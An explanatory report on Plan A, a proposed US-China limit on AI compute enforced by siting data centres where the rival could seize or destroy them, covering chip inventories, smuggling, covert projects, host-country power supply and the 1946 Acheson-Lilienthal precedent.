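# Enforcing a US-China limit on AI computing power by placing data centres within the rival's reach

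## The proposal and the terms it needs

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) a state may hold, or on what the state may do with it. Some researchers want the United States and China to adopt one because they fear that a race between the two would end in AI systems that nobody controls, or in one government or company with power over everyone else. A few of the proposals would enforce the limit by having each state put its data centres, which house AI chips, where the other could seize, switch off or destroy them. The fullest version is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

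Placing data centres within the rival's reach is meant to solve an enforcement problem. Both governments may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each may like best to race while the other holds back. Courts can punish cheating within a country, but no court or police force can make Washington or Beijing close a data centre. Each side therefore needs its own way to ensure that the other would not gain from breaking the limit. Even a government with no wish to cheat needs this, because it has a reason to break the limit first if it expects its rival to cheat.

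### Why limit compute

Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips. Researchers count it in chips or, because chips differ in power, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the group's earlier scenario AI 2027, projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times the March 2025 level.

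AI progress also depends on data, skilled people and algorithms, but a government can hardly count ideas, and people can email them across borders. Chips are easier to find. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in big companies' large data centres. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* that the largest sites cover as much ground as a small city and use the output of entire power plants.

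Few firms make AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). Alexander's short list of important firms adds the manufacturers Intel, in the US, and SMIC, in China, and the chip designers Nvidia and Huawei. If the US and China agreed on a limit, they could station auditors at every important factory.

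This advantage may not last. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that researchers will probably find a learning algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, which limits on giant clusters would miss. Another commenter answered that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Alexander partly shares the worry and expects chips and algorithms to improve until academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Anyone could then hide the machines, and he thinks the parties should get what they want from a deal within a few decades.

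### What the limit could cover

The simplest limit is a cap on the chips a state holds. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson leans towards a version of this that would ban new compute and new fabs (chip factories) and let AI improve slowly through better software. Another kind of limit restricts what the chips do. Kokotajlo has floated a domestic American rule under which the leading companies would use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that they now use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by something like 25 to 50 per cent. Governments could also cap how fast the stock of chips grows.

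Plan A mainly restricts how computing power is used. It would ban an intelligence explosion, the very fast AI progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves them. Companies would publish what happens in their training data centres while keeping customers' use private, and they would continue building data centres. In the scenario's later years, growth becomes so fast that governments cap it too, through tradable permits for compute and robots, but by then the stock is enormous.

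That growth is why Plan A needs a way to get rid of data centres. By Forethought's reading of the AI Futures Project's supplements, compute rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than it would have in 2030, so a year of progress would take about two weeks. After four tenfold increases, it would run 625 times faster, and the same progress would take about 14 hours. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the fivefold figure is a modelling assumption, but more compute would still mean a faster explosion even if the figure were well off. A deal that lasted ten years and then collapsed with all the new chips intact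 could leave both countries worse off than no deal. Plan A is meant to eliminate the new compute if the deal collapses, which would return each side to roughly what it had at the start.

A restriction on use is harder to draft than a cap on chips, because both governments can count excess chips but may disagree about whether research is dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes headway in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. China's regulators think the work is fine and America's think it is dangerous. The two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes this passage and objects that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes short of destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that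 the group had debated how much structure to prescribe, and that openness combined with the threat of destruction would still improve on the present. That may be true, but the reply doesn't define the violations that would be punished.

### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan's politics to a fairy tale.

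The first step is to count the chips. In the outline by Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments order chip firms to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors to check. They find existing chips by looking for giant data centres and by following the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them.

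The parties then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each side's auditors may inspect the other's sites and install equipment that monitors the work there. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

The pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the scenario's rule that the US and China put their new data centres in outside countries that are "least secure against their rival's military intervention". America's new data centres go to Mongolia, on China's border, and China's go to Canada. (The American plan of 1946 for atomic plants also relied on placing them so that no country could gain too much by seizing those on its soil.) Mongolia and Canada, the host states, receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy, while the US and China remain the owner states.

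Each country could also shut down its rival's new chips, which would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from that country. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that either this or placing data centres within the rival's reach might be enough alone, but that he would use both because each addresses a doubt about the other. A politician may suspect that engineers can hack or bypass a code. Troops who can walk into a building are harder to fool, but voters may be less willing to accept a site in Mongolia.

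These terms apply to compute built after the deal. As insurance in case everything else fails, each state also keeps chips in cold storage, switched off and outside the rival's reach, in amounts that match what it held before the deal.

The arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Each side can destroy or disable the other's data centres if the agreement breaks down. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, presents MACD as something humanity enters on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any AI project that threatens them, with or without an agreement.

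### Seizure, disabling and destruction

In the story, if the deal dissolves, America and Canada move to take over the Chinese data centres in Canada, and the Chinese operators destroy their own chips to keep them from the Americans. China moves to take over the American data centres in Mongolia, with the same result. The destruction is therefore indirect, and anyone designing such a deal has to distinguish the threat from the expected outcome.

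Seizure means taking control of a data centre, by law or by force, after which the taker may be able to use it. Disabling means making the chips stop working without damaging the building, usually by sending or withholding a remote signal. Destruction means ruining the chips or the equipment they depend on, whether the attacker or the owner does it.

Suppose that states A and B each have 10 million H100-equivalents of computing power, 4 million of which are within the other's reach. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a seized data centre keeps working.

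| Event | A holds (millions) | B holds (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B seizes A's exposed chips | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| B disables or destroys them | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Each seizes the other's | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each disables or destroys the other's | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Seizure transfers compute to the rival, so the total stays at 20 million. A race after a round of seizures would go as fast as one before it, which defeats Plan A's aim of undoing the build-up. Seizure also gives B a reason to invent a violation, because B ends with 14 million whether or not A broke a rule. Disabling or destroying the compute lowers the total. B still pulls ahead, by 10 million to 6 million, but it gains no compute, and if A does the same to B's compute, both are down to 6 million.

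Much therefore depends on whether the operators in the building destroy their chips before soldiers arrive. Kokotajlo says they "presumably" would. If they hesitate, or if the soldiers are quick, the outcome changes from the one in Plan A's last line to the one in the table's second line.

Disabling chips and destroying them differ mainly in how long the effect lasts. A disabled chip is still in its rack and its owner may find a way to revive it, but an owner whose chips are destroyed must buy or make new ones.

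### What must hold for the threat to work

No US-China arrangement of this kind exists. The two presidents' interest is recent. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their coming meeting. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which the governments do not yet have. The evidence on whether the plan would hold is therefore indirect. It comes from deterrence theory, prototypes of chips and monitoring devices, arms-control treaties, and past events that resemble one part of the scheme, such as a government's takeover of a foreign company's plant.

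Four conditions must all hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent.

Most chips must be within the rival's reach, because a state that hides enough of them can lose every declared data centre and continue developing AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state developing AI covertly on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A larger hidden share would shorten that time.

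Each side must detect the other's violation within the breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation until the violator has an advantage that punishment can no longer undo. By the arithmetic above, this could be days in 2033. The evidence may also be poor. The critic who faulted the plan for missing procedures points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of a forbidden AI project may be the opinion of experts who disagree.

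The punishment must work, and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, accepts how much depends on it. In a supplement that hardlyworking1 relays, he endorses building more data centres only if monitoring and MACD are both reliable, and only if covert projects are dangerous enough to make fast progress worthwhile. Davidson adds that a violator could copy its AI models to a safe place before its data centres are destroyed, and could rebuild quickly if its fabs survived.

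Finally, the punisher must be willing to act, which is the condition that worries Davidson most. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from striking first, but under MACD the same fear discourages a state from punishing a violation. If the US cheats and China destroys the American data centres, China can expect to lose its own, whereas both countries keep theirs if China does nothing. Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and wants them to be, so that no government attacks data centres over a tariff. He expects a state to accept those losses only to stop something it fears more. A violation could therefore be frightening enough to matter but not enough to punish, and he concedes that the violator might then go ahead.

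## Counting the chips that the limit covers

A government can threaten only the chips it can find. If China declares 2 million H100-equivalents and hides another 300,000, the US can seize or disable at most the declared 2 million. If it did so, the hidden chips would become more valuable, because they would be among the few still running. The count would also determine how many chips each side may keep in cold storage.

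Listing the chips that each side admits to having is fairly easy. The hard part is gaining confidence that the list is complete.

### Methods, from sales records to chips that report their location

A count would start with sales records, because so few firms sell AI chips. The research group Epoch AI already estimates sales from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and publishes the results in a database, *AI Chip Sales*. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The margin of error is large. For the chips that Google designs itself, the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap of about 7 per cent of the world's AI compute. Auditors with access to the companies' books could count much more accurately,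 but even perfect sales records would not show whether the first buyer had resold the chips.

Auditors could use factory records to check how many chips designers report selling. Every AI chip uses advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much of each the leading designers consume. Auditors inside the factories could count the same inputs directly. If a plant had packaged more chips than the designer reported selling, the auditors would know how many were missing, but not where those chips were.

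Outsiders' counts are weakest for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a total and expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one.

The next method is to make owners declare what they hold. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, Plan A would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Some readers called this Orwellian. Alexander, who runs the blog, answers that the US regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. The comparison is fair for companies, which face prosecution if they lie, but not for a government that wants to hide chips,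 since it would be keeping the register itself. Even a false declaration, though, would give inspectors a specific claim to disprove.

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building and compare the result with sales records. To find an undeclared building, they need a lead and the right to follow it up at short notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore combines challenge inspections with whistleblowers and intelligence work. Military sites would be the hardest to enter. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI devices in weapons, and governments would probably resist visits to military data centres for similar reasons. Inspection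 is still closer to ready than most verification technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on measures such as inspectors and satellites.

Outsiders can find large data centres using satellite images and electricity records. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A site with 100,000 of them would draw about 67 megawatts, and its owner would struggle to hide the power lines and cooling equipment. Outsiders can also estimate a known site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in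 Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But they could miss a smaller site next to a steelworks, or chips scattered among ordinary servers.

A chip could also report where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. The test can show that a chip is still near its registered address. It can't locate unplugged chips or older ones that lack the feature, and it fails if a smuggler extracts the key and answers from somewhere else.

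Location checks are at an early stage in both law and products. A US senator introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for export-controlled AI chips, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Nvidia described location-verification software in December 2025, but installing it would be optional, and smugglers would not do so. Neither the bill nor the software would cover the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so these chips are a small part of the world's total, but Washington has little control over them.

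### The estimate of 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5 per cent appears to come from its modelling of how a state would cheat, and nobody has tested it on real chips. A reader commenting on the group's *Plan A*, a post about further research, quotes the key passage from the supplement on covert projects. In that scenario, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and both countries carry out their parts competently. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The group is 80 per cent confident in that range, and the 98.5 per cent figure seems to be roughly what remains if China obtains 1.4 per cent.

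That passage is about the world's compute, whereas Alexander writes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips in audited sites. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A secret stock of 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would therefore equal about 14 per cent of all the compute in China, and the US might be able to see only 86 per cent of China's chips rather than 98.5 per cent.

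A hidden stock of chips may still be tolerable if the covert project is slow enough. The AI Futures Project's post gives a slowdown of about sixfold for a tenfold cut in compute, close to the fivefold figure used earlier, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would take about 26 years to match one year's progress by a project with all of it. Across the range, it would take between 10 and 44 years, which fits the group's estimate of more than a decade.

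This arithmetic leaves out algorithms. One reader objected that a covert project could copy each improvement that companies published under Plan A. One of the plan's authors replies that this is why the plan lets compute grow while holding algorithms back, since ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Counting chips also wouldn't prevent a secret project from recreating the forbidden algorithms on its own, a problem the same reader raised.

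The group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Two of the estimate's assumptions look fragile, because Beijing could start diverting chips more than a year ahead if it saw a deal coming, and American officials might carry out the plan badly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also expects that the two governments could build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have. However, the estimate describes only the start of the deal, and inspectors would have years to find what they had missed.

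### What 1.5 per cent amounts to

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's national shares apply, the US had 14.4 million and China 2 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and the example assumes that training uses half of that. The training run in the last column needs 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the maximum that MIRI's draft would allow.

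| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 30,000 | 20 | 386 days |
| 1.5% of America's chips | 216,000 | 144 | 54 days |
| 1.4% of the world's chips | 280,000 | 187 | 41 days |

A rule that lets each side leave 1.5 per cent of its chips unaccounted for would favour the US, which could hide seven times as many chips as China. China would need more than a year for the training run under the version of the estimate that gives it 30,000 chips, and six weeks under the version that gives it 280,000. Less efficient training could double or triple these times.

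The stock figures are also out of date. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew as fast, the chip and power figures would be 2.5 times as high by the end of 2026, and the training times would be 60% shorter.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues start by choosing how many chips a site may hold without monitoring. They suggest no more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ban threshold and a week to reach the monitoring threshold, so a single unmonitored site could do little harm.

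The threshold of sixteen H100s is far too low to enforce with satellites or power data. That many chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car delivers, so enforcement would depend on sales records and informers. A cheat could also link together many sites that are each within the limit. A hundred such sites would reach 10²⁴ operations in a week if they could train together without losing efficiency, which is doubtful over ordinary internet connections.

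The low number does make violations easier to recognise. Nearly every AI chip in serious use would have to move to a monitored site. A single modern Nvidia rack, which can hold 72 chips, would be a violation anywhere else, whereas Plan A has no such clear threshold.

### How well anyone tracks chips now

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the amount smuggled gives some idea of how well sales records and customs checks work without China's help. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

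Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. At the median estimate, that leaves some 360,000 with no public trace, or 1.8 per cent of the world stock, which is above the 1.4 per cent at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is rough, because smugglers had several years instead of one and American intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. Under Plan A, Beijing would also have to show its chips to inspectors. But the estimate of 98.5 per cent is for a tracking system that the governments would have to build, and the present one performs worse.

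Trade statistics can expose smuggling, though often late. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, long after the servers had arrived. Smugglers also disguise the goods. Roko's Basilisk describes a case in which workers reportedly replaced Nvidia's labels with a fake company's.

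Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is a harder case because a chip can arrive at its declared destination while its real owner remains unclear. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) examines the ownership structure behind the company, which American officials were already scrutinising. It lists Megaspeed among three pathways by which restricted chips likely reach Chinese users, alongside university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. At MIRI's 2025 price, $4.6 billion would buy about 147,000 H100s, nearly five times the hidden stock in the table's first row. It has not been proven that any of these imports were diverted, but an inspector would still need to know whose total to add them to.

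In November 2026 the US and nine partners signed a declaration that commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but Malaysia, Indonesia and China did not. China's foreign ministry said that it opposed closed groupings in the field. An inventory for a US-China limit would need Chinese customs officers to help search for smuggled chips.

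### Where a chip stands and who uses it

A chip can serve a foreign user without moving. Roko's Basilisk recounts that the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 Nvidia racks containing 2,304 chips, and a Chinese AI start-up gained access to them through a legal cloud contract. A location check would have found the chips where they belonged. According to WireScreen, the Chinese military's Joint Logistics Support Force also rents time on chips, through a contract worth about $2.8 million with the commercial provider Paratera. The military uses the data centre over a network, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

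American rules first focused on chip sales, and they had gaps. In June, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a loophole that let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries buy restricted chips. Commerce Department guidance let firms that had bought chips without a licence keep using them, and did not require chip producers to do any new checks on who was behind an order. The US rule of 16 November 2026 covers remote access through overseas data centres. A chip inventory is little help in enforcing that rule because it doesn't show who is using the chips. Officials need the provider's customer records, which may name only a shell company.

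Renting could add substantially to the compute China uses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those, they would add 900,000 to the 2 million in China. The public count in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would not show the change, because it attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns it. Use is hard to estimate even for a well-known American laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind uses between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its own research and its cloud customers.

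A compute limit has to specify whether a chip counts against the state that owns it, the state where it is located or the state whose companies use it. If the limit covered only ownership, China could stay within its quota and rent additional computing power. A provider can cut off rented compute by closing an account, which is easier than shutting down a data centre that China owns, but the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

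ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify their clients. A compute limit could require the same of providers in the US, China and third countries. Inspectors would still have to check the providers' records, particularly if a provider belongs to a government that wants to cheat.

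## Choosing where the data centres stand

Once inspectors know how many chips a state has, the parties must agree where those chips may run. Location determines whether the rival could seize a data centre with police or troops, or could only destroy it with missiles, and whether the owner could prevent this. A site in a third country also gives that country's government a say, because a data centre in Mongolia, for example, would need Mongolian land, power and permission.

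Accounts of Plan A differ on how many data centres would move abroad. Davidson's critique for Forethought describes the US putting nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, whereas Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that only those built after the deal would go abroad. The difference shrinks as new chips are added. If compute rises a hundredfold by 2033, chips from before the deal will provide about 1 per cent of the total.

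### Four placements

| Placement | Rival's reach | Owner's ability to defend | Distance from cities | Power and cost | Host's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, under inspection | Missiles, sabotage or a remote signal | Strong | Often short | Cheapest, no move needed | Not needed |
| On the rival's soil | Police can walk in | Almost none | Rival's choice | Ample in China, tighter in the US | Part of the deal |
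| In a third country near the rival | Troops can cross a border | Weak | Can be long | Depends on the host | Essential |
| Spread over many countries | Partial | Varies | Can be long | Owner can pick good sites | Needed from every host |

Keeping data centres at home avoids a costly wait for new buildings and grid connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Most of America's data centres are also already at home. In May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States.

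If a data centre is in its owner's home territory, the rival can physically reach it only by attacking that territory. Kokotajlo gives the example of the data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, where a Chinese missile strike could easily lead to a world war. A strike on a remote site in Alaska or Xinjiang would endanger fewer people, but it would still be an attack on the homeland. Home placement therefore suits governments that trust "continue" messages to enforce the limit.

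Data centres on the rival's soil are the easiest for the rival to shut down. If American chips stood in China, Chinese police could close the site without crossing a border or asking a third government. China also has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it could power them. But Washington has spent years trying to keep advanced chips out of China, and this arrangement would send them there in large numbers. Beijing would have the same worry about its own chips in the US. Plan A's openness about research would leave fewer secrets to steal, but customers' data would still be private, and the host's security services would be close to the machines.

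Placing the data centres in a third country near the rival is a compromise. The rival's troops can reach the site quickly, but its officials don't control it from day to day. However, the troops have to enter another country. This may be a small difficulty for the US in Canada, since the two governments act together in the story. China has no such partnership with Mongolia, and unless Mongolia had agreed in advance to let Chinese forces in, China would have to invade to carry out the punishment.

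The last option is to divide the sites among many hosts. In the earlier invented example, B could seize 4 million of A's H100-equivalents and lead by 14 million to 6 million. If A instead divides the 4 million equally among five countries and B can reach only one, B can seize just 0.8 million and lead by 10.8 million to 9.2 million. But B can then destroy only 0.8 million if A cheats. Spreading the sites makes theft less tempting but punishment weaker, so it suits an agreement when theft is the main worry, as it was for the American planners of 1946.

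### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The consultants delivered their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), on 16 March. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

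The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic industries that nations ran for themselves. They expected inspectors to quarrel with governments and still fail to learn what each country was doing. They also thought competition itself was dangerous. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium occur in relatively few places, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that national rivalry over them might produce "intolerable tensions". The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and every plant that could make the explosive material for bombs.

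Even under international ownership, atomic plants would have to stand in some country, and that country's army could seize them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore recommended distributing plants and stockpiles so that no country could gain atomic supremacy by suddenly seizing those on its soil. Other countries would have enough plants left to start ahead in an arms race, or they could attack the aggressor at once. The report called such a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent" and anticipated that other nations would respond alone or together. It set no quota for each country, but proposed that the authority's charter lay down principles for locating plants so that nations could maintain a "strategic balance".

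President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version, presented in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The US would also keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, answered that states should ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

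The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the Baruch Plan mainly because of the veto, foreign control of Soviet industry and who would disarm first. Where to put the nuclear plants was a lesser issue, so the plan's failure is weak evidence against distributing sites. There is no evidence in favour either, because nobody built the plants. The dispute over who would disarm first is more instructive. Moscow would have had to open its territory while Washington still held the only bombs, and a state that moves its data centres first would face a similar risk.

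Some of the reasoning behind the 1946 plan also applies to chips. A few factories make nearly all of them, much as a few places hold the rich uranium deposits, and soldiers entering a data centre would be as visible as soldiers entering a reactor. The largest difference is ownership. No nation owned a plant under the 1946 plan, so any seizure was a violation, whereas under Plan A the US still owns its data centres in Mongolia and a Chinese takeover is the permitted punishment. If Chinese troops entered those buildings, other governments would have to decide whether China was enforcing the agreement or using it as a pretext to steal from the US.

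A state could also make use of a seized data centre sooner than a seized reactor. After taking a reactor, it would still have to run it, extract the plutonium and build a weapon, which would give others time to react. It could start using a working data centre within days if the software was intact and the centre didn't need a continue message to keep running. The 1946 plan also assumed that several regions would hold plants, whereas most of today's AI compute belongs to one country.

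Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so the parties could correct a lopsided distribution as they replaced the chips. They would have to keep correcting it, because a country that received newer chips than its neighbours would upset the balance even if the number of data centres in each country stayed the same.

### Whether Mongolia and Canada have the power

Mongolia has between 1.5 and 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, much of it in old coal plants that also heat the cities. It can import a few hundred megawatts more from Russia and China. Canada has roughly 150 gigawatts, a large share of it hydroelectric. The table compares these figures with AI loads. It uses 1.75 gigawatts for Mongolia, and takes the national stocks and the figure of 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent from the previous section.

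| Load | Gigawatts | Share of Mongolia's capacity | Share of Canada's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large AI site | 1 | 57% | 0.7% |
| China's AI chips, end of 2025 | 1.3 | 77% | 0.9% |
| America's AI chips, end of 2025 | 9.6 | 550% | 6% |
| America's AI chips, end of 2026, if the stock grew 2.5-fold | 24 | 1,370% | 16% |

A single large site would take more than half of Mongolia's generating capacity, and the country has little to spare in winter. The American fleet of 2025 would need five or six times what Mongolia has. Plan A would not move existing chips, but this helps only briefly, because growth at the 2026 rate would add about 14 gigawatts in one year. The addition may be smaller, since newer chips do more work per watt. Even at half that amount, Mongolia would have to build four times its present generating capacity in a year.

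The later years of Plan A are harder still. If compute rises a hundredfold by 2033 while chips become ten times as efficient, power demand rises tenfold. An American fleet that started at 9.6 gigawatts would then need 96, more than fifty times Mongolia's present capacity. The scenario's fast-building robots might close the gap, but the first data centres would have to open before most of those robots existed. According to Davidson, Plan A also confines each side's fabs and robots to zones that the rival can easily destroy, since a violator could otherwise rebuild. If those zones were abroad too, their factories would compete with the data centres for the same electricity.

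China could supply the power. Even 24 gigawatts is less than 1 per cent of its generating capacity, and southern Mongolia borders the Chinese grid. China could then stop the US data centres without bloodshed by cutting the power, but it might also be tempted to do this in a trade dispute because it is so easy. Data cables would be similarly vulnerable, because any cable into Mongolia must cross Russia or China. American operators could instead build their own coal plants and use satellite links, though the links would have more delay and less bandwidth than cables.

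Canada passes the test easily. China's whole stock at the end of 2025 would use under 1 per cent of Canadian generating capacity, and the tenfold rise assumed above would bring it to about 9 per cent. Chinese chips may need more power for the same work, and Canadian grids are heavily loaded in winter, but these are ordinary planning problems. The Carnegie Endowment also ranks Canada among the top five countries for locating data centres.

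Plan A's map therefore assigns the larger fleet to the much smaller grid. Kokotajlo isn't committed to either country, so a designer could look for a better host near China. Kazakhstan has about 25 gigawatts of capacity and Vietnam more than 80, although both need most of it themselves. Vietnam's long coast is another drawback, because the American navy could defend the data centres from there, whereas Mongolia is attractive because the US can hardly reach it.

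Mongolia's main strength as a site is that it has so much land far from cities. It has about 3.5 million people in an area nearly three times the size of France, and roughly half of them live in the capital. Canada has similarly empty land near its northern dams. In either country, a fight over a data centre could take place far from any town, though the technicians inside would still be at risk.

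### Who guards the sites

The data centres need guards to keep out thieves and saboteurs. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats access controls, guarding and inspection as prerequisites for monitoring, because someone must ensure that the monitoring devices are installed and wired correctly. The guards must be strong enough for these tasks but too weak to hold off the rival's army.

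Davidson worries that a violator would prepare its defence before anyone noticed the violation. It could get ready to disrupt the rival's military operations and to airdrop troops to hold its data centres for the few days it needed. He suggests as a possible remedy that the US keep no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres, and that China accept the same rule.

Mongolia's location would make a data centre there hard for the United States to defend and easy for China to reach. The country borders only Russia and China, so American aircraft could not bring in troops without crossing Russian or Chinese airspace. A Chinese column driving at 50 kilometres an hour would reach a site 200 kilometres inside the border in four hours. Chinese forces would have to cross an ocean to defend a site in Canada, while the American military is next door and works closely with Canada's.

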